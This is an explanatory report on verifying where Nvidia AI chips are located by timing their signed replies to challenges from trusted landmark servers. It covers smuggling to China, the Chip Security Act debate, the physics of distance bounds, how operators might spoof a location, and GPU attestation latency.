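# Locating AI chips by timing their signed responses: accuracy and spoofing limits

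## What a timed, signed GPU response is meant to show

Delay-based location verification is a way to check over the internet roughly where a computer chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip sends it back with a digital signature, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Researchers developed most of these schemes for cloud storage, where a customer might want to know whether the provider had moved data to another country to save money. In 2024, Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

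GPUs (graphics processing units) are the processors that train and run large AI models. Nvidia is the leading designer, and the US government forbids the sale of its best GPUs to China, but some get there anyway. The method is meant to let a GPU already in a data center provide good evidence, with no new hardware, that it is in Malaysia, say, and not in Shenzhen.

### One round of the test

Suppose a company has bought a GPU for a data center in Malaysia. Whoever runs the GPU is the operator, who also controls the host computer around it and its network connection, and who may be dishonest. Somewhere in the region, perhaps in Singapore, stands a landmark: a trusted server at a known location. The verifier, which could be the chip maker, an auditor or a regulator, judges the timings. One round goes like this:

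1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, the challenge, sends it to the GPU and starts its clock.
2. The challenge crosses the network to the data center, where the host computer hands it to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs a message containing the challenge, using a private key built into the chip, its attestation key.
4. The signed reply travels back, and the landmark stops its clock when it arrives. The interval is the round-trip time.
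5. With the clock stopped, the landmark checks the signature, and the verifier compares the round-trip time with the longest it will accept for a GPU in that data center.

In Brass and Aarne's simplified account, the chip sends the first message, which contains the time, though they note that either side could begin. If the landmark begins, it needs only its own clock.

Attestation is when a device proves remotely what it is and what state it is in, such as which software it is running. A mobile network does something cruder when it compares a handset's identity number with a list of stolen phones, but that number is easy to copy. A GPU instead produces signatures with an attestation key, a secret that should never leave the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but can't use it to make new ones.

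A valid signature over the challenge therefore proves which chip answered, and that it answered after the landmark sent the challenge, because nobody could have known the random number beforehand. The signature does not show where the chip is, since a smuggled GPU in Shenzhen signs just as well as one in Malaysia. The response time limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply cannot have come over fibre from more than 1,000 km away. This maximum distance is called the distance bound. Timing without a signature would not locate the GPU either, because the operator could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer promptly while the GPU worked somewhere else.

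A fast reply shows that the GPU is near the landmark, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than a signal can travel. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply shows very little, because the GPU may be in China, the network may be congested, or the host computer and the chip may need a long time to produce a signature. This last delay, the response time, looks the same as distance in the landmark's measurement, and each millisecond of it adds about 100 km to the bound.

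The signature identifies a chip only while its key stays secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary who physically has the chip might extract the key. The operator might also relay the challenge to a GPU elsewhere and pass back that GPU's genuine reply. This adds travel time, which the verifier will notice only if its time limit is tight enough.

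### Smuggled GPUs

US export controls work mostly at the point of sale. Nvidia may not sell China its H100 or any chip from the newer Blackwell generation, and may sell the H200 there only on a case-by-case basis. Chips are much harder to track after a lawful sale to a third country. Grunewald told Transformer that GPUs are usually smuggled by a distributor or shell company that imports them legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

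Estimates of total GPU smuggling vary widely, largely because they count different things. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that analyzes trade and procurement records, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That figure is a minimum, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The Financial Times, cited by Transformer, put the flow at $1 billion in three months. The highest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that smuggled GPUs make up about a third of China's AI computing power and possibly most of it. Nvidia responded that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, in a statement that appears in The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia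 B300s on China IPs*. That figure is also a minimum, and probably well below the true total, because smugglers try to avoid being caught.

### Why not satellite positioning or an IP address?

Brass and Aarne sorted the available methods for locating a device into three families. In asset-reported methods, the device works out its own position, usually from GPS satellites, and reports it with an error of about 3 to 100 metres. Topology-based methods infer position from the device's surroundings on a network, such as its IP address and nearby cell towers or wifi stations, and can come within 50 to 500 metres in towns. Delay-based methods, which time signals between the device and a server, have errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

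Timing is by far the least precise method, but the ranking changes once the operator has a reason to lie. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. One research team built a working attack for about $200, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. An attestation key doesn't help, because a GPU that receives counterfeit signals will compute a false position and put a valid signature on it. Satellite reception is also poor in data centers, which are full of metal and radio interference. The research literature describes receivers that resist spoofing, but they need extra hardware, and an AI chip has little room for it. The encrypted GPS frequencies are for military use.

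IP addresses are also unreliable, because an address shows where traffic joins the internet, and the hardware may be somewhere else. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs, a Blackwell model, at addresses that lookup services place in China. Lava cautioned, as The Vanguard USA reported, that a proxy or VPN could be routing the traffic through China from hardware in another country. A smuggler can likewise make hardware in China appear to be elsewhere by routing its traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration, costing less than $120, of spoofing against topology-based methods.

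How much this matters depends on who is cheating. A large American technology company has a lot to lose from exposure and little to gain from lying, so Brass and Aarne think GPS or an IP lookup might be enough. They worry more about shell companies that will spend heavily but fear discovery, and about state agencies that do not fear it. For those two groups, they find only delay-based methods promising, because the operator cannot forge the evidence in the direction that would help. They do not call the method unbreakable. For instance, a private fibre line can carry signals faster than a verifier expects if the verifier has only measured ordinary internet traffic.

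### Two problems of different difficulty

The IAPS report separates two tasks. The General Geolocation Problem is to locate a chip wherever it is, precisely enough for every use a regulator might have, including matching chips against a registry of declared addresses, finding missing chips, and spotting clusters large enough to train a major AI model. Spotting clusters requires precision of a few kilometres, and Brass and Aarne list several unresolved obstacles to it. The Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem is only to show that a chip is not in a restricted country.

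The anti-smuggling task needs only country-level precision. For a GPU in Malaysia, the verifier does not have to know the building or even the city, as long as the circle around the landmark set by the distance bound does not reach China. An error of several hundred kilometres can therefore be harmless. There is far less room for a slow reply when the GPU is closer to China or Russia. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao on the Chinese coast, and Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

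Brass and Aarne tested this narrower task on real network timings for a case involving Japan and China, and thought it worth adding to chips as soon as possible. They believed it would need only software and would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. That now looks low, since a later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reported in 2025, was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each. Even the upper figure is small compared with the sums in the criminal cases, one of which concerns $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers.

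### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and eight House members from both parties followed with a companion bill. The House bill would make chip companies include location-verifying technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, the same month the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

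The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose timed challenges but wouldn't require them, which makes it looser than most of the debate about it suggests. Under the central clause, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the department must, within a year of enactment, require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted it, using techniques that are feasible at the time. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits qualify. Rehman objects that the word "periodic" permits inspections on a predictable schedule, which would give an operator time to move the evidence. Chip makers would also have to notify the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according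 to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

At the start of December 2026 the bill was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Eastland's sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said that the bill had changed little and that the full defence package could appear within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

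### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry objects that nobody has shown the technology works. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade bodies in asking for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that the objection is circular because the associations want proof at global scale before deployment, and only deployment could provide it. The group also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

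Nvidia's own view is harder to establish. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster also said they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But former congressional staff told the news outlet Semafor that Nvidia said in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and would be easy to spoof anyway, according to a summary of the story in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

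Both accounts are recollections of private conversations, and neither proves much. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its own software for verifying which GPUs a customer has and where they are. This makes it hard to argue that locating a cooperative customer's GPUs is infeasible. The industry's doubts are more convincing on whether a test can withstand an operator who is trying to defeat it.

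Other critics doubt that even a correct location is useful. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that a GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, and measuring distance can't reveal who is renting the machine. Congress has taken up remote access by Chinese firms in separate legislation.

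The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It judges the candidate methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It ranks timed challenges, which it calls ping-based location verification, above other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video. Only physical inspection matched them for feasibility, and its cost rises with the number of chips. *Tracking AI Chips* recommends using timing to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up.

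They are noticeably less enthusiastic than Brass and Aarne were two years earlier. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expect the system to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but they think its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. One is that even in the best conditions the method could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, which draws on an article in IEEE Spectrum. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China. Another is that a GPU in storage or off the network sends no reply.

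CSET proposes letting each company start with whichever form of verification it prefers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would consider a mandate only after a testing period, and a certified third party would run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. By proposing a testing period, CSET accepts a good part of the industry's case, that the method is unproven in the field. But CSET wants the trials to happen under the law, while the trade associations wanted the review to come before it.

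## How a round-trip time becomes a limit on distance

Any field trial of timed challenges would convert times into distances with the same short calculation. It comes from distance bounding, a technique for setting an upper limit on how far away another device can be. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013), a paper about aircraft tracking, credits the original protocol to David Chaum and Stefan Brands. Many later versions use radio, while a GPU's reply usually travels through glass fibre, so the formula uses a different signal speed but the reasoning is the same.

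### The formula

The round-trip time, R, has three parts: the challenge's journey out, the response time P inside the host computer and the GPU, and the reply's journey back. Let d be the distance from the landmark to the GPU, and v the fastest speed at which a signal can travel anywhere on the route. However much the route winds, it is at least d long in each direction, so each journey takes at least d/v. The two journeys together take R − P, so

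2d/v ≤ R − P

and therefore

d ≤ v(R − P)/2

*Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) gives the same formula for radio, with the speed of light as v.

The outbound and return journeys can take different amounts of time, because internet traffic often goes out by one route and back by another. In its outline of how to build the system, IAPS has the landmark halve the round-trip time to get a one-way delay, which assumes that both directions are equally fast. If that assumption is wrong, an estimate of the distance could be wrong too, but the upper limit on distance still holds because it depends only on the total round-trip time.

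A verifier who does not know the response time P has to treat it as zero, which gives d ≤ vR/2. This is always safe, because leaving P in the round trip can only make the circle larger. Subtracting a response time gives a smaller circle, but it must be a minimum that the GPU and its host cannot beat. Suppose the verifier subtracts 1 ms from the round trip of a GPU that can answer in 0.4 ms. At fibre speed, the circle's radius is then up to 60 km too small, and the GPU may be outside it. Subtracting the average response time is therefore unsafe, even if the verifier has measured it well.

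### How fast signals travel

Light travels 299,792 km per second in a vacuum, or about 300 km per millisecond. The round trip covers the distance twice, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 150 km to the distance bound. In glass, light travels about a third slower, at roughly 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond adds about 100 km.

The fibre rule of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time is rounded and slightly too tight. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a paper on internet resilience, uses a signal speed of 204,000 km/s, which gives 102 km per millisecond. Over a 20 ms round trip the difference is 40 km, which matters only if the restricted country begins right at the edge of the circle.

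| Medium | Speed | Bound per ms of round trip | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 299,792 km/s | 150 km | Laser links between satellites |
| Microwaves through air | about 299,700 km/s | 150 km | Chains of towers, often built for financial trading |
| Hollow-core fibre | about 294,000 km/s | 147 km | Some data center routes and trading lines |
| Ordinary glass fibre | 200,000–204,000 km/s | 100–102 km | Nearly everywhere |

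Hollow-core fibre guides light through a channel of air or gas instead of solid glass. Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026) reports that China Telecom and two partners sent data through 1,007.48 km of it in 3.43 ms one way, or 98% of the speed of light in a vacuum. Ordinary fibre needs about 5 ms for that distance. Microsoft Azure's *How hollow core fiber is accelerating AI* describes the fibre as 47% faster than glass. RCR Wireless' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* (2026) reports 32% less delay in a São Paulo test, which is equivalent to a 47% increase in speed.

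Hollow-core fibre is in commercial use, but it is scarce. A commercial line for financial traffic runs between Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and Global Times' *China completes world's 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* reports more than ten commercial and pilot projects in Asia, Europe and other regions. Franco's *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km* reports a round trip of under a millisecond on the trading link between the two cities' stock exchanges. Microsoft has routes in production and plans another 15,000 km over two years, according to RCR Wireless. Amazon's cloud division makes its own version and says it wants more than suppliers can deliver.

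Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. Trading firms use them between Chicago and New Jersey and between London and Frankfurt, because saving a few milliseconds is worth money to them. Each tower must be in sight of the next, so a link needs a relay every few dozen kilometres, and a long sea crossing is impractical.

Laser links between satellites carry signals at the full vacuum speed of light, but a signal first has to climb to orbit and then come back down. For satellites 500 km up, simple geometry shows that a straight fibre is quicker if the two ends are less than about 900 km apart, even with a satellite exactly midway. Commercial service is much slower than the geometry allows. Round trips on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, typically take more than 20 ms because traffic also waits for transmission slots and passes through ground stations.

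### Which speed the verifier may assume

A verifier who assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, rather than at the speed of light in a vacuum, gets a circle with less than half the area. That circle is correct if the operator has only ordinary fibre, but it fails if part of the route uses a faster medium. Replacing 1,000 km of glass fibre with hollow-core fibre cuts the round trip by about 3 ms, so the verifier would place the GPU up to 300 km too close.

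Research on chip location mostly uses the speed of light in standard fibre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls this figure conservative, which it is for ordinary internet traffic but not for an operator with access to a faster line. The same assumption matters in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes building a 5G radio into the GPU's package and timing replies through a nearby base station. In its simulations, honest replies vary by 2.60 ms, and the verifier rejects every reply that an attacker relays over 300 km of fibre, because the detour adds 3 ms. Over hollow-core fibre, the detour would add only about 2 ms, and some of those replies would pass.

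The alternative is to assume the vacuum speed of light, which no operator can beat. IAPS considered this as a precaution against fast radio and satellite links but, after moderate experimentation with real ping times, thought that honest chips might fail the location check more than half the time. An honest chip's traffic still goes through optical fiber, where it travels at two-thirds of the speed the verifier assumes.

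The burden that assuming the vacuum speed places on an honest operator depends heavily on where the landmark is. Suppose the restricted border is D kilometres from the landmark and the honest GPU is a kilometres from it. The vacuum limit allows a round trip of 2D/300 ms, and the honest reply needs at least 2a/200 ms over glass. Even with perfectly straight fibre and no response time, the GPU can pass only if a is less than two-thirds of D. An honest GPU nearly as far from the landmark as the border is will therefore fail. If the landmark is very close to the GPU, the vacuum assumption makes little difference to an honest operator, so there is little reason to risk using the fibre speed.

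### Conditions for a valid bound

Besides the right speed, the distance limit requires an unpredictable challenge. If the operator could predict the challenge, it could have the GPU sign the answer in advance and store it on a computer beside the landmark.

The reply must also depend on the challenge, and the landmark must keep its clock running until the part that depends on the challenge has arrived. Most replies begin with information that is the same every time. If the landmark stopped the clock at the first byte, an operator could send that information early and the signature later. Signing a message that contains the challenge prevents this, as long as the landmark stops the clock only after the whole signature has arrived.

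The landmark's clock has to be trustworthy, but it doesn't have to be exceptionally accurate. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a one-microsecond error moves the bound by 150 metres, which is irrelevant here, while a one-millisecond error moves it by 150 km. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, are more worried about someone breaking into the landmark and altering its timestamps.

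Finally, the verifier has to know where the landmark is. An error in the landmark's position shifts the whole circle, so the verifier has to enlarge the radius by the size of the possible error. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026), which tests the claimed locations of machines that scan the internet, adds a margin of 50 to 300 km, depending on how precisely each measuring point's position is known. A verifier that installed its own landmarks would need almost no margin.

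### Why a slow reply proves nothing

Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because an operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 40 ms, and we assume the signal travels at fibre speed, the GPU is within 4,000 km of the landmark. That circle contains all of Malaysia and also Shenzhen, so the reply could come from a GPU that is where it should be, on a congested network, or from one that has been smuggled. The formula can't be used to calculate how much more likely the reply makes smuggling.

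For the same reason, a landmark inside China is of limited use. A fast reply to a server in Shenzhen would prove that the GPU was nearby, but the operator of a smuggled GPU would delay the reply, and a slow reply does not show that the GPU is somewhere else. A verifier can therefore confirm that a GPU is in a permitted area but cannot prove that it is in a forbidden one if the operator wants to hide it, so the useful landmarks are those close to GPUs with honest operators.

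How to treat a slow reply is a policy choice. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a GPU is in a restricted location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. This gives operators a reason to answer quickly, but it also puts the burden of every network fault on honest operators. Under this rule, the operator would have to explain a slow reply, but an inspector would still have to find out where the GPU is.

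### A bound is not an estimate

Most methods for locating machines on the internet estimate location from how far away a machine with a given delay usually is, rather than using the formula above. Real traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so its effective speed is well below the speed of light in glass. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) cites measurements that put it between two-ninths and four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. At those speeds, a 3 ms round trip suggests a distance of 100 to 200 km, while the bound at fibre speed is 300 km.

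The estimate is closer to the truth for ordinary traffic, but the full fibre speed is a safer limit. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* uses the full fibre speed to reject false claims, even though only 0.04% of the measured paths in the work it cites were faster than four-ninths of the vacuum speed, the upper end of the estimated range. The higher limit is even more appropriate for GPUs, because nobody chose those measured paths for their speed, while an operator who wants to deceive can choose an unusually fast one.

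IAPS proposes having landmarks measure the delays between one another, then fitting a curve so that about 95% of the observed distances for a given delay fall below it. The outline calls the result a maximum possible distance, which is misleading because about 5% of the observations used to fit the curve lie above it. A verifier could reasonably use such a curve to decide which GPUs deserve a closer look, but should not use it to declare that a GPU cannot be in China.

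The distinction also clears up a common worry about dark fibre, which is unused cable that a company can lease for itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists it among the ways to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A private line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet, so it can defeat a limit based on typical delays. It cannot defeat a bound calculated at fibre speed, because light travels no faster in dark fibre than in any other glass. Hollow-core fibre, microwaves and satellites can defeat that bound, but nothing can defeat one calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum.

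### Taking the fastest of many replies

Network delays vary from one moment to the next, so a landmark sends several challenges (IAPS suggests about 20) and keeps the shortest round trip. Congestion, a busy host or a detour can only lengthen the time, so every reply gives a valid bound, and the fastest gives the smallest circle. Averaging works better in most kinds of measurement, where errors go both ways and partly cancel out. Here an average would still give a valid bound, but a larger circle.

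A dishonest operator can't beat a physical limit by trying repeatedly, because no signal travels faster than light. Repeated attempts can help if the limit is based on typical delays, since an occasional reply may be fast enough to pass. The minimum round-trip time also limits the GPU's distance only if the GPU hasn't moved. A fast reply on Monday shows that the GPU was nearby on Monday, but it may have been moved by Thursday.

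Relying on the minimum has a weakness: a single wrong reading can determine the result. When Alpay and Alpay timed a rented Nvidia B200 from 169 probes of RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, one probe recorded a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Alpay and Alpay blamed a wrong entry for the probe's location and discarded the reading.

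### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark gives a disc on the map, and the GPU has to be in the area where all the discs overlap. Adding a landmark can shrink this area but can't enlarge it, so a landmark with a slow connection doesn't make the estimate worse. If two discs don't overlap, something is wrong with the data, such as a false landmark position or two machines answering at the same address. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* discards a machine if the gap between its discs is more than 50 km.

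Distance estimates are less safe to combine than upper limits. Each estimate places the GPU at roughly a certain distance, which gives a ring rather than a disc, and if one ring is too small, the overlap may exclude the true location. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that deal with this by giving each place on the map a probability and choosing the most likely one. This is a sensible way to find a cooperative machine, but the result is no longer guaranteed.

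How well the discs narrow down a location depends mainly on the nearest landmark. In one test, Alpay and Alpay used a rented machine that its provider said was in Sofia. The smallest of the 30 discs had a radius of 3,168 km, and their overlap ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, including Singapore and New York, but not Reykjavik. For the B200, the nearest RIPE Atlas probe had a round trip of 0.79 ms, which at fibre speed limits the machine to a disc with a radius of 79 km, and all 11 false locations were ruled out. Fitting a position to many probe readings gave an estimate within 44 km of the claimed data center.

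These radii are smaller than a verifier could expect from signed challenges. The probes timed the host's reply to a connection attempt, which was very fast because it needs no signature from the GPU. They also located only the host's network connection, so showing that the GPU was attached to that host takes separate evidence.

### A landmark in Singapore and a GPU in Johor

Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges a GPU that the operator says is in a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, and the fastest of 20 replies takes 3 ms. The verifier does not know how much of that time the GPU spent producing its response, so it subtracts nothing.

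At fibre speed the GPU is within 3 × 100 = 300 km of the landmark, about the distance to Kuala Lumpur. At vacuum speed the radius is 450 km. Both circles also contain Singapore and part of Sumatra in Indonesia, so the reply does not confirm that the GPU is in Johor, or even in Malaysia, but it rules out China. Apart from the islands and reefs that China holds in the disputed Paracel and Spratly groups, the nearest part of China is the south coast of Hainan, about 1,970 km from Singapore.

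The calculation also works in reverse. The delay budget is the longest round trip that still excludes the restricted country, and it equals 2D/v, where D is the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted point. For Hainan it comes to:

- 2 × 1,970 / 200 = 19.7 ms at fibre speed
- 2 × 1,970 / 300 = 13.1 ms at vacuum speed

A reply after 10 ms rules out Hainan whether the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum or in fibre, while a reply after 25 ms is consistent with Hainan under both assumptions. Between 13.1 and 19.7 ms, whether a reply rules out Hainan depends on what link the operator could have used. A straight hollow-core cable from Hainan would allow a round trip of about 13.4 ms, though no such cable is known to exist. A satellite link would allow about 15 ms with the best possible geometry and no waiting. In theory, either could return a reply sooner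 than the 19.7 ms fibre limit allows.

The verifier can use the stricter limit for this pair of places. If the data center is 30 km from the landmark, light needs 0.3 ms to go there and back through straight fibre. That leaves 12.8 ms of the vacuum budget for detours, congestion, the host computer and the GPU's signature. In Johor the network should use little of that time, so whether an honest GPU passes will depend mostly on how long it takes to sign. Landmarks much closer to a restricted border have far smaller budgets.

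## How long Hopper and Blackwell GPUs take to answer

After allowing for light's round trip from Singapore, the GPU in Johor has about 12.8 ms to sign its reply. Nvidia's Hopper generation of data center GPUs includes the H100 and H200, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. GPUs of both generations can sign a reply to a challenge, but Nvidia's documentation for Fleet Intelligence, its service for verifying customers' GPUs, describes the process without giving a response time. The rest of the computer should add well under a millisecond if the server is not overloaded, so whether the GPU answers in time depends almost entirely on one small processor inside it.

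### What a slow answer costs

Unless the verifier subtracts some of it, the response time enlarges the distance bound as follows:

| Response time | Added radius at fibre speed | Added radius at vacuum speed | Area of a disc with the fibre-speed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 1 km | 1.5 km | A small town |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | About the size of Belgium |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Slightly smaller than India |
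| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km | Half the Earth |
| 1 s | 100,000 km | 150,000 km | The whole Earth |

Two places on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart along the surface. A signal can travel that distance and back in 200 ms at fibre speed, or in about 133 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a GPU takes longer than this to answer, the disc covers the whole Earth, even when the GPU is in the same room as the landmark. The reply still proves that the chip is switched on, is connected and has its key, but it doesn't narrow down the chip's location unless the verifier subtracts some of the response time.

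In Johor the limit is much lower. The budget for excluding Hainan is 13.1 ms if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in vacuum. A GPU that takes 10 ms to answer leaves about 3 ms for the network, which should be enough over such a short distance, but one that takes 15 ms fails every time. At fibre speed the budget is 19.7 ms, so the 15 ms GPU passes with more than 4 ms left for the network. A few extra milliseconds of GPU response time can therefore prevent the verifier from using vacuum speed, the safer assumption.

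### The path through the machine

Nvidia's GPUs can already answer challenges because of confidential computing, a set of features that let customers run programs on a rented machine without its owner seeing their data. Before sending anything secret, a customer sends the GPU a request for proof that it is genuine and that its firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, is unmodified. The request and the reply follow an industry standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The request includes a 32-byte random number, so a landmark can use its own challenge as that number. Nvidia's *Command Reference* for its attestation tool, nvattest, includes an option for supplying the number.

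The challenge passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Receives the challenge and copies it into the host's memory | A few microseconds |
| Operating system, attestation software and GPU driver | Wake up, read the challenge and turn it into a request to the GPU | Tens of microseconds on an idle host, milliseconds on a busy one |
| PCIe link | Carries the request from the host to the GPU | About a microsecond |
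| GPU's security processor | Collects the measurements and signs them with the challenge | Depends on the GPU and its firmware |
| The way back | The same stages in reverse, with a longer message | Usually under 100 microseconds |

The microsecond figures are typical orders of magnitude for ordinary servers, not measurements of a Hopper or Blackwell machine. Even if the real delays are several times longer, the host and its connections add only tens of kilometres to the distance bound.

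The security processor is separate from the parts of the GPU that do AI arithmetic and is far less powerful. It first collects the measurements, which are mostly hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the GPU's firmware and settings. According to Nvidia, the Fleet Intelligence software obtains these measurements from the GPU at run time. If the GPU computed the hashes at startup, collecting them only means copying a few kilobytes, but recomputing some of them for each request would take longer. A location check doesn't need the measurements, but an ordinary attestation includes them.

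The processor then signs the request and the response together. On the H100, it uses the signature algorithm ECDSA with the elliptic curve P-384 and the hash function SHA-384. Because the signature covers the challenge, the GPU can't finish signing before the challenge arrives, so at least part of the calculation has to happen while the landmark is timing the response.

Other hardware gives some idea of how long a signature might take. A core of a modern server processor can produce a P-384 signature in about a millisecond or less, while the security chips on PC motherboards often need 100 ms or more. The GPU's security processor could plausibly fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much of the calculation it does in dedicated circuits. A signing time of a millisecond would hardly matter in Johor, but 100 ms would widen the distance bound to cover half the Earth.

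Anyone with a suitable GPU can get an upper limit on its signing time by timing a whole attestation on the host. That time also includes starting the program, loading the driver and fetching certificates, so signing may account for very little of it. If nvattest took two seconds, for example, the GPU might have signed in 5 ms or in 1.9 seconds, so the result would not show that the GPU is too slow for a location check.

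The reply is longer than the challenge, but its length adds little to the distance bound. Even a 10-kilobyte reply takes only 80 microseconds to send at one gigabit per second, which adds 8 km, and data center connections are usually much faster.

### Checks that can wait

Much of the work in a full attestation can happen after the response has been timed. Once the signature has arrived, the landmark can verify it, trace the chain of certificates from the GPU's key back to Nvidia, and check whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.

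The measurements can also be checked later. In Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces with each firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's command-line tool collects evidence and checks it in separate steps, and can save the evidence to a file in between.

Some existing services combine these steps in a way that would ruin a distance measurement. In Intel's combined attestation of its processors and Nvidia's GPUs, a program on the host collects evidence from both and sends it to Intel, which passes the GPU's part on to Nvidia. If the landmark waited for the final verdict, its measurement would include the time taken by both companies' servers and by the Intel processor's evidence, so a location check needs the GPU's reply to go straight to the landmark.

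Opening a new encrypted connection can also add delay, usually two extra round trips before any data can flow. If the network round trip is 10 ms and the host has to open a second connection to reply to the challenge, the exchange takes 30 ms plus the response time, and the distance bound at fibre speed rises from 1,000 km to 3,000 km. The host can avoid this delay by opening the second connection before the challenge arrives.

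Attesting GPUs in batches causes a similar problem. A typical AI server has eight GPUs, and both Intel's service and Nvidia's tools can attest several together, which helps a customer check whether the whole machine is trustworthy. But if the GPUs answer one after another, taking 50 ms each, and the host sends all the replies together, the batch takes 400 ms, which is too long to limit the location of any of them. The landmark should send each GPU its own challenge and time the replies separately.

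### A steady delay can be subtracted

A slow GPU can still provide a useful bound if its delay stays about the same. Its response time has a fixed part, which is the minimum the GPU takes, and a variable part that comes from waiting. If the verifier knows the fixed part, it can subtract that part, so only the variable part enlarges the circle.

Suppose one GPU takes 80 to 82 ms to answer and another takes 5 to 45 ms. The second gives a tighter distance estimate if nothing is subtracted from the response time. Once each GPU's minimum answer time is subtracted, the first adds at most 2 ms, or 200 km at fibre speed, while an average reply from the second might add 20 ms, or 2,000 km.

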